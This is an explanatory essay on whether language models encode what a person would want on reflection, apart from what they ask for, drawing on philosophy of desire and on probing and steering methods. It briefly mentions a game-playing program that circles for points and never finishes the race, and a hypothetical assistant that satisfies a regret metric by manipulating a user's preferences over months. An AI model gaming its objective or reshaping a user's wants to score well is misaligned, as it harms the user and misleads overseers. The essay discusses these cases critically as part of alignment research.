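# Whether language models represent what a person would want on reflection, as distinct from what they ask for

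## What a person asks for, means, aims at and needs

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People's requests to these assistants are an imperfect guide to what they want. Someone may ask for a thing that will not serve their purpose, or want something tonight that they would not want tomorrow. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would have them act, have long debated which of these wants an assistant should serve. A separate and more empirical question is whether a model distinguishes these wants at all, meaning whether the numbers inside it as it processes a message carry information about what the sender would want on reflection as well as what the sender has asked for.

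### A letter at midnight

In a hypothetical case, Ruth has had a row with her manager, and at midnight she asks an assistant to write a resignation letter that tells him exactly what she thinks. At least five facts about Ruth affect what a good reply would be.

Ruth's *stated request* is what her words literally ask for, a resignation letter that includes her full opinion of her manager. Her *communicative intent* is what she is trying to get by sending the message, whether or not she says so. She may want a letter to send, or she may want somebody to hear how angry she is, in which case a finished draft is irrelevant. Her *final goal* is the outcome the request is meant to bring about, which is an end to being treated badly.

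The *reflective want* is what Ruth would want for herself, as she actually is, if she had better information and time to think calmly. The next morning, realizing that a new employer will ask this manager for a reference, she would want to send a short, civil letter or none at all. Her *need* is what would be good for her, whether or not she would ever want it, such as a night's sleep and a wage until she finds other work. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) argues that a person needs something when how well their life can be expected to go depends on it. Colton also separates weighty needs, such as rent money or a friend, from the need for a match to light a cigarette. Ruth's need for a wage is weighty, unlike her need for a stamp for her letter.

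Suppose that Colin sends the same words at the same hour. He has planned his letter for months, has signed a contract with another firm and has already thought about the reference. He wants a text to send, and he too wants the bad treatment to end. He would stand by every line on any later morning. Colin knows and accepts that the letter may still be bad for him, since in a small trade a manager with a grudge can keep someone from getting work years later.

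Together, the two cases show that any two of the five notions can differ. If Ruth wants to be heard, a polished letter meets her stated request but misses her communicative intent. Meeting either one can still leave her final goal unmet. She can hand in the letter and then work a month's notice under a manager who treats her worse, or she can feel heard that night and still have to face him in the morning. The short letter she would want in the morning is neither what she asked for nor what she was after. She will probably still have the same final goal by then, but if she had mainly wanted to humiliate the manager, she might not. She needs sleep but is neither asking for it nor trying to get it, and resigning with no savings would achieve her final goal but lose her the wage she needs. Colin's letter shows that reflective want and need can differ, because he would endorse it on reflection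 even if it harmed him.

Ruth and Colin send identical messages, so an assistant can't tell from the words alone what each of them would want in the morning. It would fail Colin if it always softened the letter, and Ruth if it always wrote the letter as asked. To tell them apart, it needs more information, such as an earlier message or the answer to a question. Knowing how people who write at midnight tend to feel the next morning would help on average, but the assistant would still get Colin wrong.

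A reflective want also differs from an ordinary desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desire by its usual effects. Someone who desires tea, for example, will typically make a cup, and will feel the urge for one if none comes. Ruth's preference for a short civil letter has no such effects at midnight. It is a fact about what she would want under other conditions, and philosophers disagree about which conditions count and why what she would want under them should carry authority.

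### Saying and meaning

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the standard account of how what a speaker means can differ from what he says. Grice, a philosopher of language, imagines two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker *said* only that the friend has not been to prison, but he may have *meant* that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way *implicature*.

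A hearer works out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Under Grice's Cooperative Principle, each party should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. More specific maxims require speakers to be as informative as necessary, avoid saying what they believe to be false, be relevant and be clear. The remark about prison looks irrelevant to the question about the job, so the hearer assumes that it is relevant and looks for a meaning that would make it so. What the speaker means also depends heavily on context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers that she has to work, meaning that she is not going. Had he asked what she was doing that day, she could have meant only that she was going to work.

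Grice defined implicature for statements, whereas Ruth's message is a request, but the idea extends naturally to requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question, and the hearer responds by closing the door. Grice wrote that his scheme should be widened to cover talk meant to direct what others do.

Grice also noticed a gap between the immediate aim of an exchange and the ultimate aims of the people in it. Two people mending a car together share the aim of getting it to run, but each may plan to drive off and leave the other stranded. Cooperation in Grice's sense requires only the shared immediate aim. An assistant could therefore be a fully competent hearer by his standard, and produce exactly the text Ruth hoped for, without any information about why she wanted it. His theory doesn't cover her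 final goal, what she would want on reflection, or what she needs.

Communicative intent, as defined above, is somewhat wider than what Grice calls meaning. Barb intends Alan to understand that she is not coming, but Ruth may want to be heard without intending anyone to notice that she does, and perhaps without having noticed it herself.

### What an assistant could serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sets out six candidates for what an AI system should align with. The table applies each to Ruth's message.

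| Target | The assistant does what... | With Ruth's message | Nearest notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she instructs it to do | writes the angry letter as worded | stated request |
| Expressed intentions | she intends it to do | gives her a text to send, or hears her out | communicative intent, in part final goal |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | if she has drafted three such letters and sent none, treats the fourth as one she will not send | none of the five |
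| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and informed | writes a short civil letter, or none | reflective want |
| Interest or well-being | is best for her, objectively speaking | tries to protect her sleep and her wage | need |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | also weighs what is owed to the manager and to colleagues | none of the five |

Gabriel finds a fault in every entry. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise its score circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but a person's intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful.

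Revealed preferences have the advantage of resting on observable data, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Ruth might have left three letters unsent because she wanted to stay, because she feared the manager, or because writing calmed her down. People also choose things that harm them, and Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little learn to want little. An assistant that went by Ruth's conduct after years under a bad manager might conclude that she was content with bad treatment.

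Informed preferences correct for ignorance and poor reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly, so whoever uses them has to estimate them by correcting what people actually say and do. Following Hume, Gabriel also points out that someone with full information and sound reasoning about means could still pursue any end, including self-harm. So what a person would want on reflection can differ from what they need, even if they know everything relevant. Aiming at well-being avoids the problem of self-harm, but what benefits one person can wrong another. Gabriel therefore favours principles that combine several of these targets, which raises the question of who chooses the principles.

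His list does not exactly match the five notions. "Expressed intentions" covers both what Ruth wants from the message and, at a stretch, what she wants it for. His informed preferences require rationality and information, whereas a reflective want also requires time and calm. The difference matters for Ruth because she lacked calm more than information. Even at midnight, she knew that employers ask for references.

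*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the list and notes that in practice developers rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough. Developers now describe their aims more broadly. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and calls for care about people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions. Both texts describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match its document. A model can reliably serve intentions or interests beyond the literal instruction only if it has information about them, so it is necessary to examine what models compute.

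### What a language model computes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, to every token that could come next. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes the list at every position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions, so each list comes to depend on all the text before it. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the list at the last position after the last layer.

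A *hidden state* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one position. The position at the end of Ruth's message, just before the reply, is of particular interest because the model computes the first word of the reply there. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) looks for a sender's communicative intent in the hidden states at this position. Whether a model represents Ruth's reflective want is also a question about its hidden states. Researchers study such questions by training simple classifiers on the states and by altering the states to see whether the output changes.

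Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict its training text. The result is a *base model*, which only continues documents. Developers can get rudimentary assistance from it by laying out the input as a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early version of this that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer. This produces an *instruction-tuned* model, the version people normally talk to. Comparing the two models helps show when a representation formed. If the base model already has it, learning to predict text was enough to produce it. If only the instruction-tuned model has it, it more likely came from post-training.

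### Why predicting text might require modelling its writers

Nothing in pre-training tells a model what any writer wanted, because the model receives text and nothing else. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that it may acquire such information all the same. He starts from a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms on that basis an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance that carries out the intention. The model sees only the utterances. But if the writer's state influences the words, then the words so far are evidence about that state, and the state is evidence about the words to come. Write $s$ for the writer's beliefs, desires and intention together, and $x_{<i}$ for the text so far. The rules of probability then give

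$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x_{<i})\, p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, s).$$

The first factor under the sum is an inference about the writer's state, and the second is a prediction of what a writer in that state would write next. A model that predicts well behaves as if it had made both.

Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type text. So the network's state contained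 information about the author, and that information influenced the output. The setup had only three types of author, though, and their beliefs determined everything they wrote.

Andreas's examples from less artificial text are narrower than his argument. In one, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and researchers could set the tone of generated reviews by fixing that unit's value. His example for desires is a test of truthful question-answering, in which a prompt describing a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%. That prompt stated the professor's wish to be truthful, so the result concerns using a stated goal, which is easier than finding an unstated one. Andreas concludes that the experiments show "narrow slices useful for specific tasks"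 and no general-purpose representation of beliefs, desires or intentions.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply the argument to present-day assistants. In their example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he has been quietly pursuing himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that a model has to work with what Linda and David each believe and desire to produce such a story, and that predicting a web forum likewise requires simulating its participants, including their goals. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*. They propose that post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and leaves the underlying machinery largely unchanged. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they write mostly about the Assistant's character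 and much less about the user.

This gives a reason to expect that models represent something about writers' desires, but it is not evidence that any particular model does, and still less that a model represents all five of the things that differ in Ruth's case. The equation describes ideal prediction and does not imply that a network computes the two factors separately, or at all, since word patterns that correlate with a writer's aims may give nearly the same predictions. Andreas adds that learning hidden variables from unlabelled data is difficult and often yields the wrong ones.

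The expectation is also stronger for some of the five notions than for others. What a writer is trying to get across shapes the next sentence, so tracking it helps a predictor a great deal. A final goal shapes the text more loosely. A reflective want may not affect the text at all, because a person who has not yet reflected is not guided by it when writing. Memoirs, advice columns and other texts contain plenty of second thoughts, from which a model could learn what people in Ruth's position tend to want the next day. But to continue the message Ruth is typing at midnight, a model only needs to track her state of mind as she types.

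## What it is to want something on reflection

A reflective want is hypothetical, so a claim about one is incomplete until it states the hypothesis. Let $i$ be a person at a particular time, and let $c$ be an *idealisation*, meaning a stated list of improvements such as more information, more time, a calm mood or consistent beliefs. Let $i^c$ be the same person with those improvements. The reflective want of $i$ under $c$ is then

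$$W_c(i) = \text{what } i^c \text{ would want for } i \text{ as } i \text{ actually is}.$$

The closing phrase matters as much as the list of improvements, because it makes Ruth's reflective want what a calm Ruth would choose for the angry Ruth. The calm Ruth could go to her manager's office at nine and tell him what he has done wrong, and she might well want to. But she would not want the Ruth of midnight to try it, because that Ruth would be shouting within a minute.

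### Changing the improvements

Suppose the company will move Ruth's manager to another branch in three weeks, and Ruth doesn't know this. The table gives a plausible answer for each of several idealisations.

| Improvement | What the improved Ruth would want for Ruth at midnight |
|---|---|
| None | the angry letter |
| Calm, no new facts | a short civil letter, or none |
| News of the move, but no calm | the angry letter, sent tonight so that it reaches him before he goes |
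| Calm and news of the move | no letter, and three weeks' patience |
| Ten years' distance | a blunter letter, if she has learnt that references seldom matter; none, if she has forgotten how bad the job was |
| Consistent beliefs | depends on whether she gives up "never burn bridges" or "always say what you think" |

Ruth and her job are the same in every row. More information on its own makes her more likely to do something rash, because she is still angry when she learns it. The ordinary idea of reflection, with better information, time and calm, is closest to the fourth row, but it doesn't specify which facts or how much time. Two researchers could therefore both try to measure what Ruth would want on reflection and get different answers without either making a mistake. For example, one might wait until morning, while the other might tell her about the move at midnight.

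### Wanting to want, and being glad afterwards

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called desires about desires "second-order desires". His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he takes the drug, he can say that he acts against his own will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who also has conflicting desires but does not care which one moves him.

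A second-order desire is one a person has now, and it may come from the same ignorance or temper as the desire it concerns. Ruth may believe at midnight that she has been meek for too long, and want to act on her anger. She then has a second-order desire in favour of sending the angry letter, although on reflection she would not want to send it. An addict who is content with his craving today could also, on reflection, want to be rid of it.

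Hindsight endorsement is also different because it depends on luck. The actual person makes this judgement after living with the results. If Ruth sends the angry letter and the company happens to dismiss her manager a week later, she may be delighted that she sent it. But she would not have wanted to send it if she had thought calmly about what she could know at the time.

### Brandt and Railton

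Definitions of this kind come from philosophers who were trying to say what makes something good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed one in 1979. He holds that a state of affairs belongs to someone's welfare only if "that person would want it if he were fully rational" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Brandt tests whether a desire is rational by what he calls *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person considers the desire in light of the relevant facts, clearly and repeatedly. A desire is rational if it survives this process or is produced by it, and irrational if it cannot survive. Loeb (1995) quotes a shorter description of the process, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The process does not rule out any goal, so if Ruth's wish to humiliate her manager survived it, that wish would be rational in Brandt's sense.

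Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what the improved person would want the unimproved one to want, whereas Brandt's definition concerns what the improved person would want. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of how that person and the sugar are constituted, and Railton thinks things attract people for similar reasons. He argues that these ordinary wants cannot settle what is good for people, because they often reflect ignorance or confusion. So he imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's own constitution, history and circumstances. We then ask the resulting person, A+, what he would want to want if he were in A's actual condition.

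Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids and drinks them, so he perks up while Lonnie stays listless. A footnote explains why the question has to be what the informed person, A+, would want his actual self, A, to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more of it for himself, yet he may well want A to want more.

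In Railton's account, clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, which Railton calls the *reduction basis*. A+ does not make anything good for A. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might put the probability of a certain rate of decay at one fifth, but the physics explains that judgement, not the reverse. Railton also expects A+'s choices to go along with A's physical and psychological well-being, so under full idealisation what A wants on reflection would usually be what A needs. Ordinary reflection falls far short of that, which is why the two can differ in a case like Colin's.

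### Comparing lives that nobody can live together

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that any approach based on fully informed preferences is "unworkable". Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument because it bears on Eliezer Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

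1. The advisor's ranking settles which life would be best for the person, so the ranking must not be wrong.
2. To rank the lives correctly, the advisor must know what each would be like for the person living it.
3. Some of that knowledge comes only from living the life.
4. An advisor who lives them one after another, with her memories intact, does not experience the later ones as the person would. If she has already spent forty years running her own firm, she can't find out what staying put is like for a Ruth who never left.
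5. An advisor who forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, may judge the same lives differently at different points, with nothing to show which judgement is right.

Gwern rejects the first premise. He argues that a demand for infallible verdicts would rule out every moral theory, since one can always invent a case that depends on a question no procedure can answer, such as a bomb that goes off only if a certain computation ever ends. He also describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell only compares lives in pairs and expects the ranking to be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa's 2006 dissertation rejects the second premise. Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense", and thinks an advisor could judge a life from facts about it. One commenter on the post accepts that the advisor's verdicts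 may vary, and holds that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for that person.

Another commenter quotes a different objection, from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, the objection goes, if a person's wants make things good for them, there is no reason to improve the person first. Railton can reply that the facts in the reduction basis make things good, and that A+ merely detects them. That reply does not work for a reflective want as defined here, because that is whatever the improved person would want. A better answer in this case is Railton's observation that people who doubt whether they should want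 something usually feel that they know too little or have not thought enough. The idealisation then removes a defect that the person already recognises.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the improved self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that it could have preferences of its own. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains her doubt by contrasting two choices. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves one's tastes as they were. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, and each life takes a certain sort of person to appreciate fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that the idea is puzzling but not that it is impossible, and that her argument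 applies only to an advisor who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing.

Rosati's other argument would apply even if the advisor were possible. It holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. To understand the options, the advisor may need feelings that the person lacks, such as empathy with the friends whose faults the person keeps pointing out. But then the advisor may care about things that the person does not care about, and the advice would not move her. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether people would care what such an advisor wanted for them. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts equate a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals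 are part of her motives, so an advisor built from those motives would take her ideals into account.

These arguments weaken theories of the good life more than they weaken the notion of a reflective want. Ruth's letter does not require anyone to compare whole lives, and a night's sleep will not make her a stranger to herself. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions resemble the modest idealisation in the fourth row of the table. Loeb objects that tying someone's good to the knowledge of their own day makes it implausibly relative. That is a serious problem for a definition of the good, but a reflective want is always relative to a stated idealisation. Murphy would do without idealised information and let actual desires settle a person's welfare, while Fumagalli (2025),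 in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, argues that the informed versions are more plausible than their critics allow. Even if Murphy is right about welfare, there is still a fact about what Ruth would want in the morning.

### When reflection or experience changes the person

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a problem that more time to think does not solve. A rational choice depends on how valuable each outcome would be. For some outcomes, such as having a first child, much of the value lies in what the experience is like, which nobody can know without having it, so a person cannot properly value the outcome beforehand. The experience may also change what the person values, so they may judge the outcome by different values afterwards.

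One reply is that people can make such choices by considering how the outcome would fit into the story of their lives, without knowing how it would feel. Ruth could decide to leave and set up on her own because it continues what she has worked for. This solves the problem of knowledge but not the change in values, which *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses. Suppose that Ruth would prefer independence if she became independent, and security if she stayed. Asking which life she prefers does not settle the matter until it is clear which of her preferences should count. Railton ties a person's good to the facts that hold at a given time and says that he cannot go into how interests evolve. We could similarly tie a reflective want to Ruth as she is tonight, which gives a definite answer but favours her present values over those she would acquire.

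The order of reflection may matter too. People improve their beliefs in steps, and an earlier step can change how they respond to a later one. If Ruth learns while furious that her manager has complained about her, she may refuse to resign, and still feel that way after she has slept. If she sleeps first, the same news may persuade her to resign without a fight. Both versions of Ruth end up calm and informed, but with different wants. Railton recognises this difficulty in a footnote, where he suggests that a long series of small changes in belief might lead to A+, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also suggests that, because people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, a description that fixed all of A+'s beliefs might come close to fixing his desires as well. That is a hypothesis about human psychology. A less ambitious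 approach is to count as Ruth's reflective want only what she would want after every reasonable order of reflection. She might then have no reflective want about resigning, but still have a firm reflective want not to insult anyone in writing.

Sen's point that people who have had little learn to want little is also a problem for reflective wants, because the improved Ruth starts from the actual Ruth's desires. Information corrects false beliefs and calm corrects a temporary mood, but neither necessarily revives a wish she gave up long ago. She could then endorse the results of her own mistreatment on reflection. The best reply is that the information should include how her desires arose. A+ knows A's history, and a woman who realises that she stopped hoping for promotion because her manager punished her for asking may start to hope again, though whether she does depends on her psychology.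 If she understands exactly what happened to her and still wants little, then that is what she wants on reflection, and anyone who thinks she deserves more has to appeal to her needs or to what other people owe her.

### Wants that people make by reflecting

So far, reflection has been a way of finding out something about Ruth. On a rival view, people construct their preferences as they think, choose and answer questions. Kanwal and Tran (2026) gather the evidence for this view in *Constructive Alignment*. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Their stated preferences vary depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and their survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option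 more than they did before, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

On this view, Ruth may have had no hidden want at midnight for a morning's thought to uncover. But a want can be predictable before she forms it. If Ruth would settle on a civil letter in nearly every way a calm morning might go, it is reasonable to say that this is what she would want on reflection. If the outcome depends on which friend calls first, there is only a range of wants she might form, with different probabilities. Most people probably have wants of both kinds, and wants about major life changes are more likely to be unsettled.

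Kanwal and Tran turn this view into a formal proposal for AI systems. They describe a course of events, which they call a trajectory and write $\tau$, as a sequence that records at each step the state of the world, the person's preferences $\theta_t$, the person's beliefs, the AI's action and the way the AI presents things. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several limits. One of these limits, which they call reflective endorsement, uses the score

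$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T).$$

Here $\theta_T$ denotes the person's preferences at the final step $T$, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by those preferences. The score is high if the person would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A policy is acceptable only if the score stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. Despite its name, the score measures hindsight endorsement, because it uses the person's actual preferences at time $T$, even if the person is ill-informed or upset by then.

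The weakness is that $\theta_T$ is itself part of $\tau$, so a system can lower the score either by making events go better or by changing the person who will judge them. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. One assistant helps Ruth write a civil letter, and six months later she slightly regrets not having said more, for a score of 0.2. Another assistant spends those six months persuading her that she is lucky to have a job at all. She stays, agrees with everything it did, and gives a score of 0. Taken alone, the limit on dissatisfaction rules out the first assistant and allows the second.

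Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The function $d$ measures distance. The total of these differences over time must stay within a budget, and no single difference may exceed a maximum. A small enough budget would restrain Ruth's second assistant, but it would also restrain one that helped her recover from years of mistreatment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a policy that pushed a person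 strongly in one direction half the time and equally strongly in the other the rest of the time. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance, the budget or the baseline, so the formulas do not yet determine which changes in a person count as reflection and which as manipulation.

### How to find out what someone would want

Nobody can question the improved person, so researchers have to use substitutes. The simplest is to *ask later*. Ruth's answer at breakfast comes from a real person who has had time to think and may be calmer. But she may still not know about her manager's move, and whatever happened overnight has affected her too. If she has already sent the letter, her answer is hindsight endorsement. Her answer is a better measure of her reflective want if the letter is still in her drafts, because she can't yet be reacting to its consequences.

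A researcher can also *inform the person and then ask*. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier work, correcting students' mistaken ideas about learning changed what the students wanted from their education. This method isolates the effect of particular facts and doesn't require a long wait. But it doesn't remove the influence of Ruth's temper, and someone has to choose which facts to tell her and how to phrase them. Railton also noticed that giving people the information they need may disturb the interests the researcher is trying to measure.

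*Asking after deliberation* lets people examine their own reasons. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a version in which a language model guides the reflection. In one study, 21 people judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple grid world was behaving respectfully. In another, 9 people judged what a self-driving car should do when any course would harm someone. Each participant commented on examples, and the model suggested which features the participant seemed to rely on and which others might matter. The participant then responded. A language model given the whole dialogue predicted participants' later judgements 9–12% more accurately than one given comments without the reflective exchange.

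That is evidence that a reflective conversation helps a model predict what a person will say afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about what the person would want on reflection. Participants labelled the 50 test cases only after the dialogue, so the comparison can't separate views they already held from views they formed while talking, perhaps at the model's suggestion. They were also asked how a machine should behave, not what they wanted for themselves.

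The remaining method is to *ask what the person wants to want*. This is quick and can reveal a conflict that doesn't show in behaviour, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict would readily say that he wants to stop craving the drug. But the answer still comes from the unimproved person. Ruth might well say she would like to be someone who sends the letter, if asked at midnight what sort of person she would like to be.

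## What would show that a model represents a reflective want

A researcher can ask Ruth at breakfast whether she still wants to send the letter, and use her answer to label the midnight conversation. The researcher can then use *linear probes* to test whether the model's hidden states already contained that information at midnight, and *steering* to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Both methods can easily give a positive result for the wrong reason, so each needs controls.

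### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher has several hundred conversations, each with a yes-or-no label. She runs the model on every conversation and records the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one position, such as the end of the user's last message. Using some of the conversations, she fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

comes close to 1 for the yes cases and close to 0 for the no cases. Here $w^\top h$ means that the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. She then checks how often the probe is right about the remaining conversations. The model itself does not change. The probe is simple on purpose, because a powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself from raw material in the hidden state.

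One control is to shuffle the labels before fitting the probe. This destroys the link between hidden states and labels, so a probe that still beats chance on new conversations points to a flaw in the experiment. In a three-class task in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy reached 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a related control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word type a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words, and called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on this one *selectivity*. Random labels can also be assigned by other features, such as a hidden state's position in the text, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses because position alone partly predicted the outcome.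 In Ruth's case, they could be assigned by the length of the conversation, since people who will stand by a request may tend to explain more before making it.

A probe can pass these controls and still rely on vocabulary, for example if people who will regret a letter swear more. A *word-count baseline* checks for this by training a classifier only on the number of times each word occurs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses runs of three to five characters for the same purpose. If such a baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond the wording. Testing on wordings absent from the training data makes the comparison more demanding, and in Kwon's study of communicative intent it reduced the word-count baseline's accuracy to chance.

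*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. It used probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for. On the ordinary test, predictions from word counts scored 83% and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94%. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the scores fell to 39% and 60%. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so it did pick up something beyond vocabulary, but the ordinary test greatly overstated how well it would do without helpful cues.

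### A thousand conversations

The same problem arises for reflective wants because people usually ask for things they would still want after thinking. A dataset might contain 1,000 invented conversations in which someone asks for help either to send a message now or to hold it back, each labeled yes if the person would, on reflection, want the message sent. The request and the reflective want agree in 800 conversations and differ in 200, and each group has equal numbers of yes and no labels.

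If the request matches the reflective want in 800 of 1,000 cases, a probe that perfectly recovers the request and nothing else predicts the reflective want with 80% accuracy overall, but 0% accuracy in the 200 cases where the two differ. A probe that is right 75% of the time in both groups has a lower overall score, yet it contains information about reflective wants that the request does not supply.

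Let $a$ be a probe's accuracy on the 800 and $d$ its accuracy on the 200. Its overall accuracy is $0.8a + 0.2d$, which depends mostly on the easy cases. The probe's answer departs from the request in a fraction $1-a$ of the 800, where it should not, and in a fraction $d$ of the 200, where it should. It therefore has information beyond the request if $d > 1 - a$, or

$$a + d > 1.$$

The request-reading probe and a coin toss both score 1 on this sum, while the 75% probe scores 1.5. Both accuracies matter because a probe fitted only to the 200 could learn to read the request and reverse it, which would give 100% on the 200 and 0% on the 800.

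A sum above 1 doesn't show that the probe uses information about the individual. If angry midnight letters make up most of the 200, the probe may have learned only to answer no to angry midnight letters. *Matched pairs*, in which two people send exactly the same message but have opposite reflective wants, rule this out. A probe that ignores the person gives both the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them and scores 50%, whatever it has learned about messages of that kind.

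### How steering works

Steering begins with a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states. This can be the probe's weights, or the average hidden state for one set of examples minus the average for a contrasting set. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength and sign of the change. If $v$ encodes that a person will stand by their request, adding it to Ruth's conversation should make the assistant respond to her more as it would to Colin.

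Any large enough disturbance can change a model's output, so the researcher also needs to steer with control directions for comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this at 109 settings. Its controls were random directions of the same length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the target behaviour, while all the controls stayed near zero. *SteerCheck* (2026) also draws random directions from the eight dimensions along which hidden states vary most. This is a harder comparison because these directions preserve more of the model's normal activity.

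Steering a model along a random direction can also change its behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed the behaviour under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The effect of the probe's direction still differed from the random one's by 18 to 34 points, but comparing it only with no steering would have misstated the size of its effect.

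Steering can also act on the form of an answer instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels and about zero when the labels were reversed. A direction that acted purely on meaning would have worked either way. Testing Ruth's case therefore requires open-ended replies as well as multiple-choice questions about what she wants.

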